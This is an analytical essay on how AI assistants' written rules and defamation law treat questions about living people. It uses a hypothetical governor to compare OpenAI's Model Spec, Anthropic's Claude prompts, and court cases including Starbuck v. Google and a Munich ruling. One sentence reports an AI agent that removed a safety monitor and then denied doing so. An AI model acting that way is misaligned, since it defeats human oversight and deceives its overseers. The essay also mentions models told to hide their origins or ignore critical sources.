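Developers have a great deal of freedom over the opinions a model expresses. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved reply is a flat no, followed by an argument. OpenAI marks "I don't have any opinions on that" as a violation because it ignores the developer's instruction. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about that instruction. A campaign could therefore build an assistant that calls Calder dishonest whenever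 anyone asks, and many users might not realize that the bias was deliberate. In the budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, many participants did not notice that a model was biased.

Explicit instructions can override even the rule against lying. In another example, a developer tells the model to hide the fact that it runs on GPT-4, and the model complies when a user asks. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to deal with products that mislead people, but those policies set conditions for customers and don't direct the model. If a campaign's assistant told voters false stories about Calder, she would have to rely mainly on OpenAI enforcing those policies and on the root rules, which bar the model from helping to break the law.

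### Objectivity and its exceptions

OpenAI's main rule on opinions has the heading "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the rule's core idea, from a 2025 version, as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". If a user asks whether Calder is honest, an assistant following this rule will by default report the fine and attribute opinions about it to her critics and supporters.

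In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the model likes the current or the former president better. In the approved reply, the model says it has no personal political beliefs and tries not to pick sides, but would be happy to discuss either president's policies and time in office. OpenAI rejects a reply that praises both and prefers the current one, and another that promises to like whichever president the user likes. This is an easy case because the question is about liking. If the user asked which president signed more laws, the model should give a number. Asking which was the better manager would fall somewhere between those two questions.

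Where there is no moral ambiguity, the objectivity rule does not apply, and OpenAI wants the model to answer plainly, without false neutrality. For example, the model should say that tall people should be allowed to play sports, and that misgendering one person would be acceptable if it would stop a nuclear war. Neither example concerns a named person, but the same reasoning would cover an official who admitted stealing from a disaster fund, and the model could tell users that the theft was wrong. The same passage warns against blanket condemnation and against trying to persuade the user, so it supports judging the act much more than judging the official's whole character.

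One of OpenAI's examples is a user who claims they will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate about building heights. In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on yes. OpenAI also wants the model to remind users who press it that its response may not reflect its developer's point of view, although the sample reply contains no such reminder. A coin flip is honest enough in this debate, since nobody could mistake it for a considered judgment. But if users demanded to know whether Calder is honest, a fair coin would give half of them "yes" and half "no", and a screenshot of a "no" could easily circulate without the joke that explained it. When the question is about a living person, the assistant would do better to keep declining and explain what the record leaves open.

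OpenAI also wants the model to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks for them. Its hardest example is a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved reply first distinguishes effective leadership from moral goodness and notes that Stalin's regime was responsible for millions of deaths. It then argues the case, starting with industrialization. OpenAI treats a refusal as a violation, even if it includes the same facts about the deaths.

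This carries over to Calder fairly easily. A debate student who asks for the case for or against her should get it, because the student has chosen the side and knows the result will be one-sided. But Calder is a sitting governor who, unlike Stalin, can be voted out of office, and a persuasive text about her may contain false claims, as many of the chatbots' arguments did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. OpenAI's separate rule that factual claims must be correct still applies to requested arguments, and it would protect Calder better than a caveat in the first sentence.

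OpenAI also says that if a user asks for a critique of the company for keeping its models closed, the model should write one and not claim that an assistant can't criticize its maker. The example is only about the company, but a model that followed it consistently would also answer hard questions about OpenAI's executives.

OpenAI's rule "No topic is off limits" covers both refusals and evasive answers. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues object to refusals for much the same reason. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about Tiananmen Square. It rejects both a plain refusal and a pleasant description of the square as a site of cultural and historical significance that omits the massacre of 1989. An assistant that responded to a question about Calder's honesty by describing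 a governor's duties would make the second mistake, and a user might not notice the omission. By this standard, Gemini should not have sent users to Google Search when they asked about Trump in 2024, and the America.gov chatbot should not have refused to discuss the 2020 election, though OpenAI's rule applied to neither.

### Opinions, motives and flattery

OpenAI separates subjectivity from uncertainty, a distinction that hedged answers often blur. When a user asks for an opinion, the model should present its answer as inherently subjective instead of sounding unsure. "I'm not certain whether Calder is a good governor" suggests that more research would settle the matter. "That depends on how much weight you give the housing law compared with the late filings" describes the problem better and is more useful to the person asking.

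For questions that have a correct answer, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for questions about the fine, because it puts a plain statement of a documented decision above a hedged one and a confident false accusation last. It doesn't apply to whether Calder is a good person, because no answer to that is right or wrong in the sense the ranking requires.

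Questions about motives are difficult because they have a true answer that may be impossible to find out. OpenAI's closest example is a question about why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply gives the reason that reports suggest, adds another possible reason, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects replies that state the motive as fact and replies that dismiss the question as speculation. An assistant could handle Calder's late filings in the same way: "Her supporters call it an oversight. Some critics suspect that she had something to hide, but the board's decision doesn't establish why she filed late." That answer is accurate and still tells the user what people are arguing about. An assistant would need to be more careful with a private citizen, because repeating a suspicion that few people have heard can itself do harm.

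The rule against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, comes closest to a written requirement that a model's opinions be stable. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question, and the model should not change its stance just to agree with the user. On subjective questions, the model can explain its interpretation and assumptions, and should give thoughtful reasons and act as a "firm sounding board".

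These instructions still allow a model's judgments to vary a good deal. A model could tell one of Calder's supporters that late filing is a minor matter and tell a critic that it is serious, giving reasons both times and getting every fact right. Whether this broke the rule would depend on why the emphasis changed, and an auditor would have to compare many answers to find out. A company that wanted stable judgments about people could extend the first part of the rule so that rewording a question could change neither the facts nor the verdict.

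OpenAI does let users ask for a slanted answer. In one of its examples, a user grows increasingly frustrated during a long conversation and no longer wants to hear about both sides. In the approved reply, the model explains that balance is the default, then promises to take the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Calder's critics can therefore get a critic's account of her if they ask for it, but the model should not guess that they want one.

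### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI has since updated the Spec, clarifying on August 18, 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Questions about living people often contain such premises. "Why did Calder take bribes?" assumes that she took them, and an assistant that lists possible motives accepts an accusation that no court has decided. A careful answer would first address the assumption and then explain what the lawsuit alleges.

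In the larger revision, on October 29, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, led by faithfulness to what people intend. The others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and taking care. The company also removed most of its style guidance and began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Objectivity remained one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

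That restriction matters more now because the revision also covers how models should use past conversations and memories. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user volunteers for Calder's opponent. It can reasonably skip explaining who Calder is, but it should not use the memory to give a harsher account of her honesty. These two uses of the memory are hard to separate in practice, because an assistant tries to include what the user will find relevant, and a volunteer for the other side will find the lawsuit very relevant.

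Constantin summarizes the revised rule as allowing the model to take a side when asked, which leaves unclear whether the user has to name the side. A user who writes "Argue that Calder is dishonest" has named one, unlike a user who asks "Is Calder honest?" or "What do you think of Calder?" Newsroom America describes the permission more narrowly, as covering a particular perspective that the user requests. On that reading, the two questions should still get a balanced answer. If a developer copied Constantin's looser version, their assistant would give its own verdict on a governor to anyone who asked.

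Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older example about the two presidents has the same weakness, because any preference would have been wrong. An example about an official with a fine, an undecided lawsuit and a popular law would teach a model more about judging people.

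Mowshowitz also noticed that the root rules now put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. This should protect a landlord or a neighbor more than a governor, whose conduct in office is public business. OpenAI also cut back what had been whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, apparently as part of retiring its guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The cuts probably matter little for people whom users ask about, as long as the rules on accuracy and privacy stay in place.

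The written rules also allow differences between products. On the day of the revision, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and flatter users less, according to the copy of its announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to Free and Go users and people who had not signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two people who asked about Calder that evening could therefore have received answers from differently tuned models under the same Spec.

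### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic's published prompts are much shorter than the Model Spec and address questions about people more directly. In *System Prompts*, the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt dated April 16, 2026 has a section on even-handedness that tells Claude to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on political topics where debate is ongoing. Claude may decline to share them, as a person might in a public or professional setting, and instead give a fair and accurate overview of the existing positions.

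The two companies differ on whether the model should deny having opinions. OpenAI's approved reply about the presidents includes "I don't have personal political beliefs", while Anthropic tells Claude that it "doesn't need to deny that it has such opinions". Anthropic's version is safer because a model's answers can have a measurable political lean whatever it believes, and a user who reads that it has no political beliefs may well conclude that its summaries have no slant either. Under OpenAI's own honesty rule, the model should be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising. A reply such as "I'd rather not take sides between politicians, though my answers can lean without my intending it" would be true and would satisfy both companies' rules.

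Another clause covers requests for a yes, a no or a single word on a complex issue, or as commentary on "contested figures". Claude can decline the short form, give a nuanced answer, and explain why a short one would not be appropriate. For example, it can avoid a one-word answer to "Is Calder corrupt?", a question with several meanings. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, keeps this clause and the one about not needing to deny opinions.

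It is a permission, however, and Claude may still answer yes or no. It also applies only to the form of the answer, so a long, nuanced reply could end in a verdict on Calder. Anthropic doesn't define a contested figure, either. A governor with a lawsuit clearly is one, but a singer whom most people like and a few accuse of cruelty may or may not be.

The clause on personal opinions covers only political topics. An executive's treatment of employees or a singer's latest album is not usually a political topic, so Claude has more freedom to judge them. A different instruction applies when a saver asks whether to buy shares because a chief executive seems trustworthy. Claude should then avoid confident financial recommendations and provide the facts the saver needs to decide.

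Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a model should usually write a persuasive case when a user requests one. Anthropic wants Claude to frame it as the case that defenders of the position would make, and to end with opposing perspectives or factual disputes, even when Claude agrees with the position. In OpenAI's Stalin example, the caveat comes at the start. Closing with the other side's arguments gives readers more information than an opening caveat, but a campaign would delete that section before posting the text.

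Anthropic is stricter about fiction. It tells Claude to avoid creative writing that involves real, named public figures and persuasive content that attributes invented quotes to them. The ban on invented quotes protects Calder from one of the more damaging things a model could write, since fake quotes spread easily and look like evidence. The wider rule has a drawback, because satire of politicians is an old and useful form of criticism, and a user who wants a comic sketch about the governor's paperwork may get one about a fictional governor instead. OpenAI's examples include a satirical article with made-up government statistics, which the model should help write. That example mentions no real person, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a sketch about Calder.

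The prompt also tells Claude when its reliable knowledge ends (January 2026 for Opus 4.7) and instructs it to acknowledge that its information may be out of date on matters such as the current status of elected officials. Even without searching, Claude could warn a user that the lawsuit against Calder might have progressed since that date.

These clauses are in Anthropic's system prompts, which apply to its website and mobile apps but not to its API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. A news site that built a chatbot on Claude would have to write its own rule about contested figures or rely on the model's training. The constitution matters more in such products. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules with examples make a particular answer easier to check, because anyone can compare a reply about two presidents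 with the one OpenAI approved. Character may be a better guide where no example fits, but an outsider will find it harder to show that an answer about Calder violated it.

The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model replied that the core prompt is followed by further instructions, which depend on the active features and include guidelines for web search and citation. Willison accepted this account, though it comes from the model itself. If it is right, the public can't read some of the rules Claude follows when choosing which pages to use for a question about a politician.

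### Pressure from governments

Governments have tried to influence these rules, mostly by complaining about bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that a July 2025 US executive order barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. A company that wants to sell to the government therefore has a reason to make its models look neutral, and unless it builds separate models for its other customers, they get the same ones.

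OpenAI began moving toward open discussion of controversial subjects before the order. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, committed the company to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create." Its research on measuring political bias came out that October, after the order. The same article on that research points out that OpenAI never defined bias, and that its measurements concentrate on particular behaviors, such as a model acting as if it had political opinions of its own. A model could avoid all of those behaviors and still be unfair to Calder, for instance by getting the lawsuit wrong.

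Missouri took a more pointed approach in July 2025, the month of the executive order. Bailey complained about one man's place in a single answer that ranked presidents on antisemitism. He objected to the order of the presidents, not to the ranking itself. The demand for internal records gave four companies a reason to worry about the next such answer.

OpenAI's objectivity rule suggests that an assistant should instead report the evidence about each president and let the user weigh it, which would probably not have satisfied Bailey either.

 

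A company that fears an investigation can stop its model from ranking politicians. This is easy to do and hard to attack, but under OpenAI's guideline, avoiding a topic only because it is controversial is a fault. Stopping the rankings would also protect officials who can demand records or threaten prosecution, as an Indian minister did after Gemini's answer about Modi. Users most need to examine the conduct of people with this power, which the landlord and the singer lack.

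Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Willison noticed that Anthropic added a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. If a politician won a large case over a chatbot's answer, companies might add clauses about named people just as quickly. When companies publish each version of their instructions with its date, outsiders can at least see such changes, as X users saw xAI's instruction about Musk and Trump.

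### The written rules applied to Calder

The table covers only written policy, because a good rule does not guarantee a good answer. Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views while its prompt called for sources from all parties. Constantin reports that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The table's entries for OpenAI combine the detailed rules of October 2025 with the objectivity default that the company kept in 2026. Where a rule has no example about a person, the entry gives the rule's most natural application. "Silent" means that the rule in that column doesn't address the question.

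| Question about Calder | OpenAI: objectivity | OpenAI: honesty, uncertainty and flattery | Anthropic: political opinions and contested figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ethics board fine her? | State the fact | Don't leave the fine out if that would mislead the user | Silent, though Claude may discuss virtually any topic factually |
| Did she keep her promises? | Report the main views of her record | Explain which promises and what standard the answer assumes | Claude may refuse a bare yes or no and give a fuller answer |
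| Is she a good person? | Report what critics and supporters think, without taking a side | Present any opinion as subjective | Claude may keep its opinion to itself without denying that it has one |
| Where does she rank among the last five governors? | Show how the order changes with the measure, and name no favorite | State the measure, and don't adjust the order to please the user | Silent on rankings, unless the user wants a one-word answer |
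| Did she file late to hide something? Is she a narcissist? | Silent on motive and diagnosis | Label possible motives as unconfirmed; silent on diagnosis | Silent in the April 2026 prompt; the Fable 5.1 prompt limits claims about anyone's motives or mental state |

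## What defamation and data protection law allow

Calder could not sue OpenAI for departing from its Model Spec, or Anthropic over a clause that Claude ignored. If an assistant told voters that she took bribes, she would have to rely on defamation law, which protects reputations against false statements. In Europe she could also use data protection law, which limits what organizations may do with information about people. A cautious company might cite legal risk to justify keeping its assistant from judging living people at all, so it matters which statements create that risk.

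### What a plaintiff has to show

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists five elements of a defamation claim under her state's law. The statement must be defamatory, meaning that it would damage someone's reputation, and it must refer to the plaintiff. The defendant must have published it to a third party, who must be able to understand it as defamatory. It must also cause injury. Other states arrange the elements differently, and Tennessee's include fault, which can be as little as negligence in failing to find out the truth.

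In defamation law, a claim is published once it reaches anyone other than the person it is about. An assistant that tells one user that Calder took bribes has therefore published the claim. If Calder typed the question herself and nobody else saw the answer, she has no defamation claim. This requirement is a practical problem for plaintiffs because they can't see what an assistant told strangers in private chats, whereas they can buy a newspaper and read what it printed.

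Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist who sued Google in the case before Adams, cited two people who had approached him about things they had read in Google's AI answers. He also cited the chatbot's own output that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the chatbot unreliable while relying on its count. Adams let Starbuck rely on the number for now, because a Delaware judge considering a motion to dismiss asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly prove the claim. At trial, Starbuck would need much better support for a figure that a chatbot produced about itself.

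### Fact and opinion in American law

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court remarked that under the First Amendment there is no such thing as a false idea, but that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. Many lower courts took this to mean that opinions were always protected from defamation suits. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A sports columnist had written that a wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl. The Court allowed Milkovich's suit to continue because, although the column was plainly opinionated, evidence could show whether he had lied.

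Under *Milkovich*, the test is whether a statement asserts or implies a fact that evidence could prove false. Adding "in my opinion" makes no difference, since a person who says "in my opinion, Jones is a liar" implies that they know of some lie. The Court's contrasting example was calling a mayor ignorant for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which nobody could prove false. The test therefore roughly matches the distinction between factual claims and evaluative opinions, except that a sentence worded as an opinion can still contain a factual claim.

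An opinion is much safer when the speaker discloses the true facts behind it. Suppose an assistant writes, "The ethics board fined Calder for late disclosures, and I think that makes her dishonest." Readers can see the whole basis for the judgment and may well find it too harsh. If the assistant writes only "Calder is dishonest", readers may assume it knows of lies or hidden accounts. The risk may be greater for an assistant than for a columnist, because many users believe a model has read everything written about Calder.

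Disclosing the facts behind a verdict protects the assistant only if those facts are true and reasonably complete. If a court had overturned the fine in March and the assistant left that out in June, its account would be misleading, and Calder could argue that the verdict implied something false. A model that answers from old training text is especially likely to make this mistake.

These rules sort six sentences about Calder roughly as follows:

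| Sentence | Under US law | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The ethics board fined Calder $12,000 for late disclosures." | Safe | It is true, and the board's decision proves it |
| "The board fined her for filing late, and voters deserved better." | Safe | The opinion rests on a true fact that the reader can see |
| "A lawsuit accuses Calder of bribery, and no court has ruled." | Safe while it remains accurate | Repeating an accusation can be defamatory, but states generally protect fair and accurate reports of court cases |
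| "She filed late to hide something." | Unclear | It could be a guess from the known facts or a claim about what she intended |
| "Calder took bribes." | Risky | Evidence could prove it false, and no court has found it true |
| "Calder is corrupt." | Unclear | On its own it may imply bribery; after an account of the fine, it may be only a harsh word for late filing |

The meaning of the last sentence depends on the question it answers. If a user asks whether Calder took bribes and the assistant replies that she is corrupt, most readers would take that as a yes. A one-word answer to "Is Calder corrupt?" is even worse, because it discloses no facts. Anthropic permits Claude to decline to give one-word answers about contested figures, and declining therefore has a legal advantage as well as an editorial one. Calling Calder a narcissist raises a similar difficulty, since people use the word both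 as an insult and as a diagnosis.

### The American cases so far

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, brought one of at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States within about two years, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The table shows how far the main cases have gone. The statements in it are the plaintiffs' allegations.

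| Case | Court | What the AI told users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Gwinnett County Superior Court, Georgia | Radio host Mark Walters was embezzling from a gun rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Delaware Superior Court | Starbuck took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol | Settled by October 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware Superior Court | Starbuck had committed sexual assault and shot a man, among 22 statements | Adams refused to dismiss it on July 24, 2026 |
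| Wolf River v. Google | Ramsey County District Court, Minnesota | The company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales | In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had tried too late to move it to federal court |
| Keene v. Google | US District Court, Northern District of Illinois | Author James Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women | Part of it survived in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint on October 14 |

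Accounts differ on how the Meta case ended. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, says it was settled, while Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped it. Both can be true, because plaintiffs usually drop a case once they settle.

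Only the Walters case has produced a judgment on evidence. Walters alleged that ChatGPT suggested he was embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation when it replied to a user researching a lawsuit that involved the foundation. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) describes how the court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. Sixteen months later, after both sides had exchanged evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI. According to Adams, Google describes the Georgia court as asking whether the context would have misled a reasonable reader and whether the person who received the answer believed it. The evidence showed that OpenAI had displayed warnings about errors, and it did not support the claim that a reasonable reader could have believed the answer.

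Google has raised the same defense at an earlier stage of its cases, with little success so far. Adams would not consider Google's warnings because nobody had yet established what they contained or which users saw them. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. In the Keene case, the judge treated whether a warning had appeared as a disputed fact, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on Bot Mutiny, a small blog that follows AI lawsuits.

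Warnings may therefore protect a company at trial without sparing it the expense of reaching trial. A general notice that AI makes mistakes applies equally to the $12,000 fine and to an invented murder, so a user can't tell which one to doubt. A note that the assistant could not confirm a specific accusation is a stronger warning because it identifies what to doubt.

The Wolf River case has the clearest account of financial harm. PPC Land reports that former customers told Wolf River they had canceled contracts after finding the supposed settlement through Google, although the state had never sued the company. Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* explains that four of the company's officers are also plaintiffs because some of the AI answers about the company named them.

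### Proving actual malice against a company

Calder would face a further obstacle because she holds public office. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained some errors. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials cannot recover damages for a falsehood about their official conduct unless they prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice in this sense does not refer to ill will. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, who include people prominent only in a particular controversy. Under *Gertz*, states may let private citizens recover for actual harm if they prove a lesser fault, such as negligence.

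An invented crime is legally riskier when the assistant attributes it to a landlord than to a governor, because the landlord would have to show only that the company was careless, not that it acted with actual malice. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene must prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure. Google and Starbuck agreed to treat Starbuck as a public figure for the motion that Adams decided.

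Actual malice depends on what somebody knew, so it is hard to apply to a model's output. When a newspaper prints a false story, a court can ask what the reporter and editor believed. Nobody at Google chose the words about Starbuck or read them before they reached a user. Adams applied the existing rule for institutions, under which a plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At an AI company, it is unclear who those people are. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not count as notice to the engineers. Adams replied that running an AI tool is a team effort and that the lawyers might be among the people responsible.

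Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invents things. In ordinary language, a person who keeps publishing statements knowing that some are false does sound reckless. But the Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. If general knowledge of errors were enough, nearly every false answer about a politician would meet the standard, and *Sullivan* would give AI companies hardly any protection.

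Specific notice is a more promising way to prove knowledge. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and again in February 2024. His lawsuit also relies on letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 statements he sued over date from August 14, two days after the second letter arrived, to October 17. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they identified. If the letters listed the same accusations, and the responsible people read them and could have acted but didn't, a jury might well infer that Google knew.

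Keene's amended complaint takes the same approach. He says he wrote to Google twice in late May 2025 and again after another false answer in June, and that it privately apologized for an unknown error in its AI. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were still making false claims about him in September 2026. An overview in 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for three murders, while one in September 2026 described him as a former drug "kingpin". Google might reply that a complaint about the murders gave it no notice that the later description was false.

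That reply shows why notice is an imperfect fit for AI systems. A newspaper can correct an article, but if a company blocks one sentence about Keene, its model may still produce a similar one tomorrow. After a complaint about Calder, the company should test many wordings of the question and record the results. The record would help the company show that it did not disregard the truth, but it could also show that the company knew its correction had failed.

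Starbuck also alleges that Google designed its AI to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence is chatbot output admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams called the theory sensational but declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The confession is weak evidence because a model that can invent a conviction can also invent a confession, and users can steer it toward either. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* that Google says Starbuck did steer the chatbot and named nobody whom its answers misled.

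Written instructions would be far better evidence of design. Outsiders could read the xAI employee's instruction telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. If a campaign's developer instructed an assistant to tell voters that Calder took bribes, knowing that no court had found this, Calder's lawyers could attribute that knowledge to a particular person.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI made up its sources. Courts have accepted fabrication as a sign of actual malice in human writers, who know when they invent a source. A model's fabrication is no evidence of what any employee knew, unless someone had already reported it. Adams counted the allegation in Starbuck's favor at this stage, but at trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

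### Where Section 230 stands

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so Calder generally can't sue a social network over what a user posts about her. The statute also defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a new accusation seems to fit that definition. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer also take the view, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), that Section 230 does not protect content that AI generates.

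Their view is persuasive but is not a court ruling. In its motion in the Starbuck case, Google made arguments about publication, actual malice and damages. It did not raise Section 230, and it assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide either question.

The immunity is most plausible when an assistant reproduces a web page word for word. If a newspaper falsely reported that Calder had pleaded guilty and the assistant quoted the sentence, the company could argue that the newspaper provided the information. That argument would be weaker if the assistant summarized the article, and very weak if the article contained no such claim. Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River all concern statements that the AI made up.

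### An opinion that nobody held

Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant in England and Wales must show that a statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to. The publisher must then prove a defense, such as truth, a burden that American law mostly doesn't impose. Section 3 provides a defense of honest opinion. The statement must be an opinion and must indicate its basis, at least in general terms. An honest person must also have been able to hold that opinion based on a fact that existed at the time of publication or on something in an earlier statement protected by legal privilege.

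Imagine that Calder is an English mayor and an assistant writes, "The ethics board fined Calder for late disclosures. She isn't honest enough for the job." The second sentence is an opinion, the first gives its basis, and an honest person could reach that view. A columnist who wrote the same words would be fairly safe. But under subsection 5, the defense fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. The defendant here is the company that provides the assistant, and probably nobody there has any opinion about Calder.

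Read literally, the subsection defeats the company's defense, because a company with no opinion of Calder doesn't hold this one. The company could answer that the rule exists to catch critics who publish opinions they don't believe, and that nobody was dishonest here. That argument fits the purpose of the defense better than its wording.

Subsection 6 makes an exception for a defendant who publishes another person's statement. The defense then fails only if the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that the author did not hold the opinion, so a newspaper can print a reader's letter without sharing the reader's view. The company might argue that the model is the author, but the law does not recognize a model as a person. Even if a judge overlooked that, Calder's lawyers could argue that the company ought to have known the model held no opinion.

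OpenAI's rules would help them, because in its approved answer about the two presidents, the model says it holds no personal political beliefs. A company that trained its model to say this would find it hard to argue in court that the model sincerely thought Calder dishonest. Anthropic avoids this contradiction by telling Claude that it need not deny having opinions, but Claude is still not a legal person.

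A better defense would be that the company itself holds the opinion in a general form. Suppose it published a rule that officials who file disclosures late fail in a duty to the public, and its assistant applied the rule to Calder. Because managers approved the rule, the company could plausibly say that it holds the resulting judgment of her conduct. It could not say the same of "She isn't honest enough for the job", which goes well beyond the rule.

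Stability would matter a great deal to this defense. If Calder's lawyers asked the assistant the same question a hundred times, and it called her dishonest in 60 answers and honest in 40, the company would struggle to show that it held either view. Consistent answers would fit the company's claim to apply a standard, though they would not prove that anybody held the opinion.

The company is better protected when the assistant attributes an opinion to someone else. If the assistant reports that a named opposition councillor considers Calder dishonest, the councillor is another person and the author of the opinion, so subsection 6 fits much better. The company would lose the protection if it knew that the councillor did not hold that opinion, or if the model had invented the remark.

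American law has no comparable sincerity test for opinions based on disclosed true facts. If such an opinion implies nothing provably false, a plaintiff has nothing to disprove, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Value judgments in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights distinguished facts from value judgments in *Lingens v. Austria* (1986). Austrian courts had fined the journalist Peter Michael Lingens for accusing Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, of the basest opportunism without being able to prove it. The European court found that this violated his freedom of expression, because a value judgment, unlike a fact, cannot be proved. It added that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals. In later cases, the court has required value judgments to have a sufficient factual basis.

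A German court has applied similar principles to an AI's opinion. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam. The AI Overview answered yes and added that the company was known for disreputable business practices. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), treated that statement mainly as opinion but still barred Google from repeating it. The opinion relied on a supposed connection with other companies that ran subscription traps, and the publisher had shown that no such connection existed.

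In balancing the publisher's reputation against Google's freedom of expression, the judges also gave Google's side less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express a conviction that anyone had formed. That reason applies to every AI opinion. They saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business. A similar problem arises in English law, where the absence of a sincere opinion might defeat the section 3 defense altogether, while in Munich it only reduced the weight on Google's side. The judges also took the opinion's untrue basis into account, so the ruling does not establish what would happen to an AI's verdict on true facts.

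The court, LG München I, treated Google as the author of the overview. Under German law, a search engine is liable for other people's pages only after it learns of an obvious violation (Vetrugno 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*), but anyone who makes a statement is directly responsible for it. The overview had rearranged its sources in its own words and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. The court noted that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the accusation.

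Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that a reader can understand the overview without opening any link, just as people read a headline without the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source. Google also pointed out that the text had since changed, but the court found that Google's algorithms might produce the old claims again. An unstable system therefore makes it harder for a company to show that a wrong has ended.

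Google had to support damaging factual claims with evidence, and anonymous customer complaints on review sites were not enough. In the United States, a plaintiff normally has to prove that a statement on a public matter is false. An assistant that repeated a rumor about Calder could therefore leave its maker in a much weaker legal position in Munich than in Delaware.

The court rejected the publisher's request to bar Google from saying that the publisher sold subscriptions in a disreputable way. The overviews contained no such statement, and the court refused to prohibit an opinion that readers could only have formed themselves from what they read. This part of the ruling favors assistants that withhold verdicts. If an assistant accurately reports Calder's fine and a user decides that she is dishonest, the user has made that judgment.

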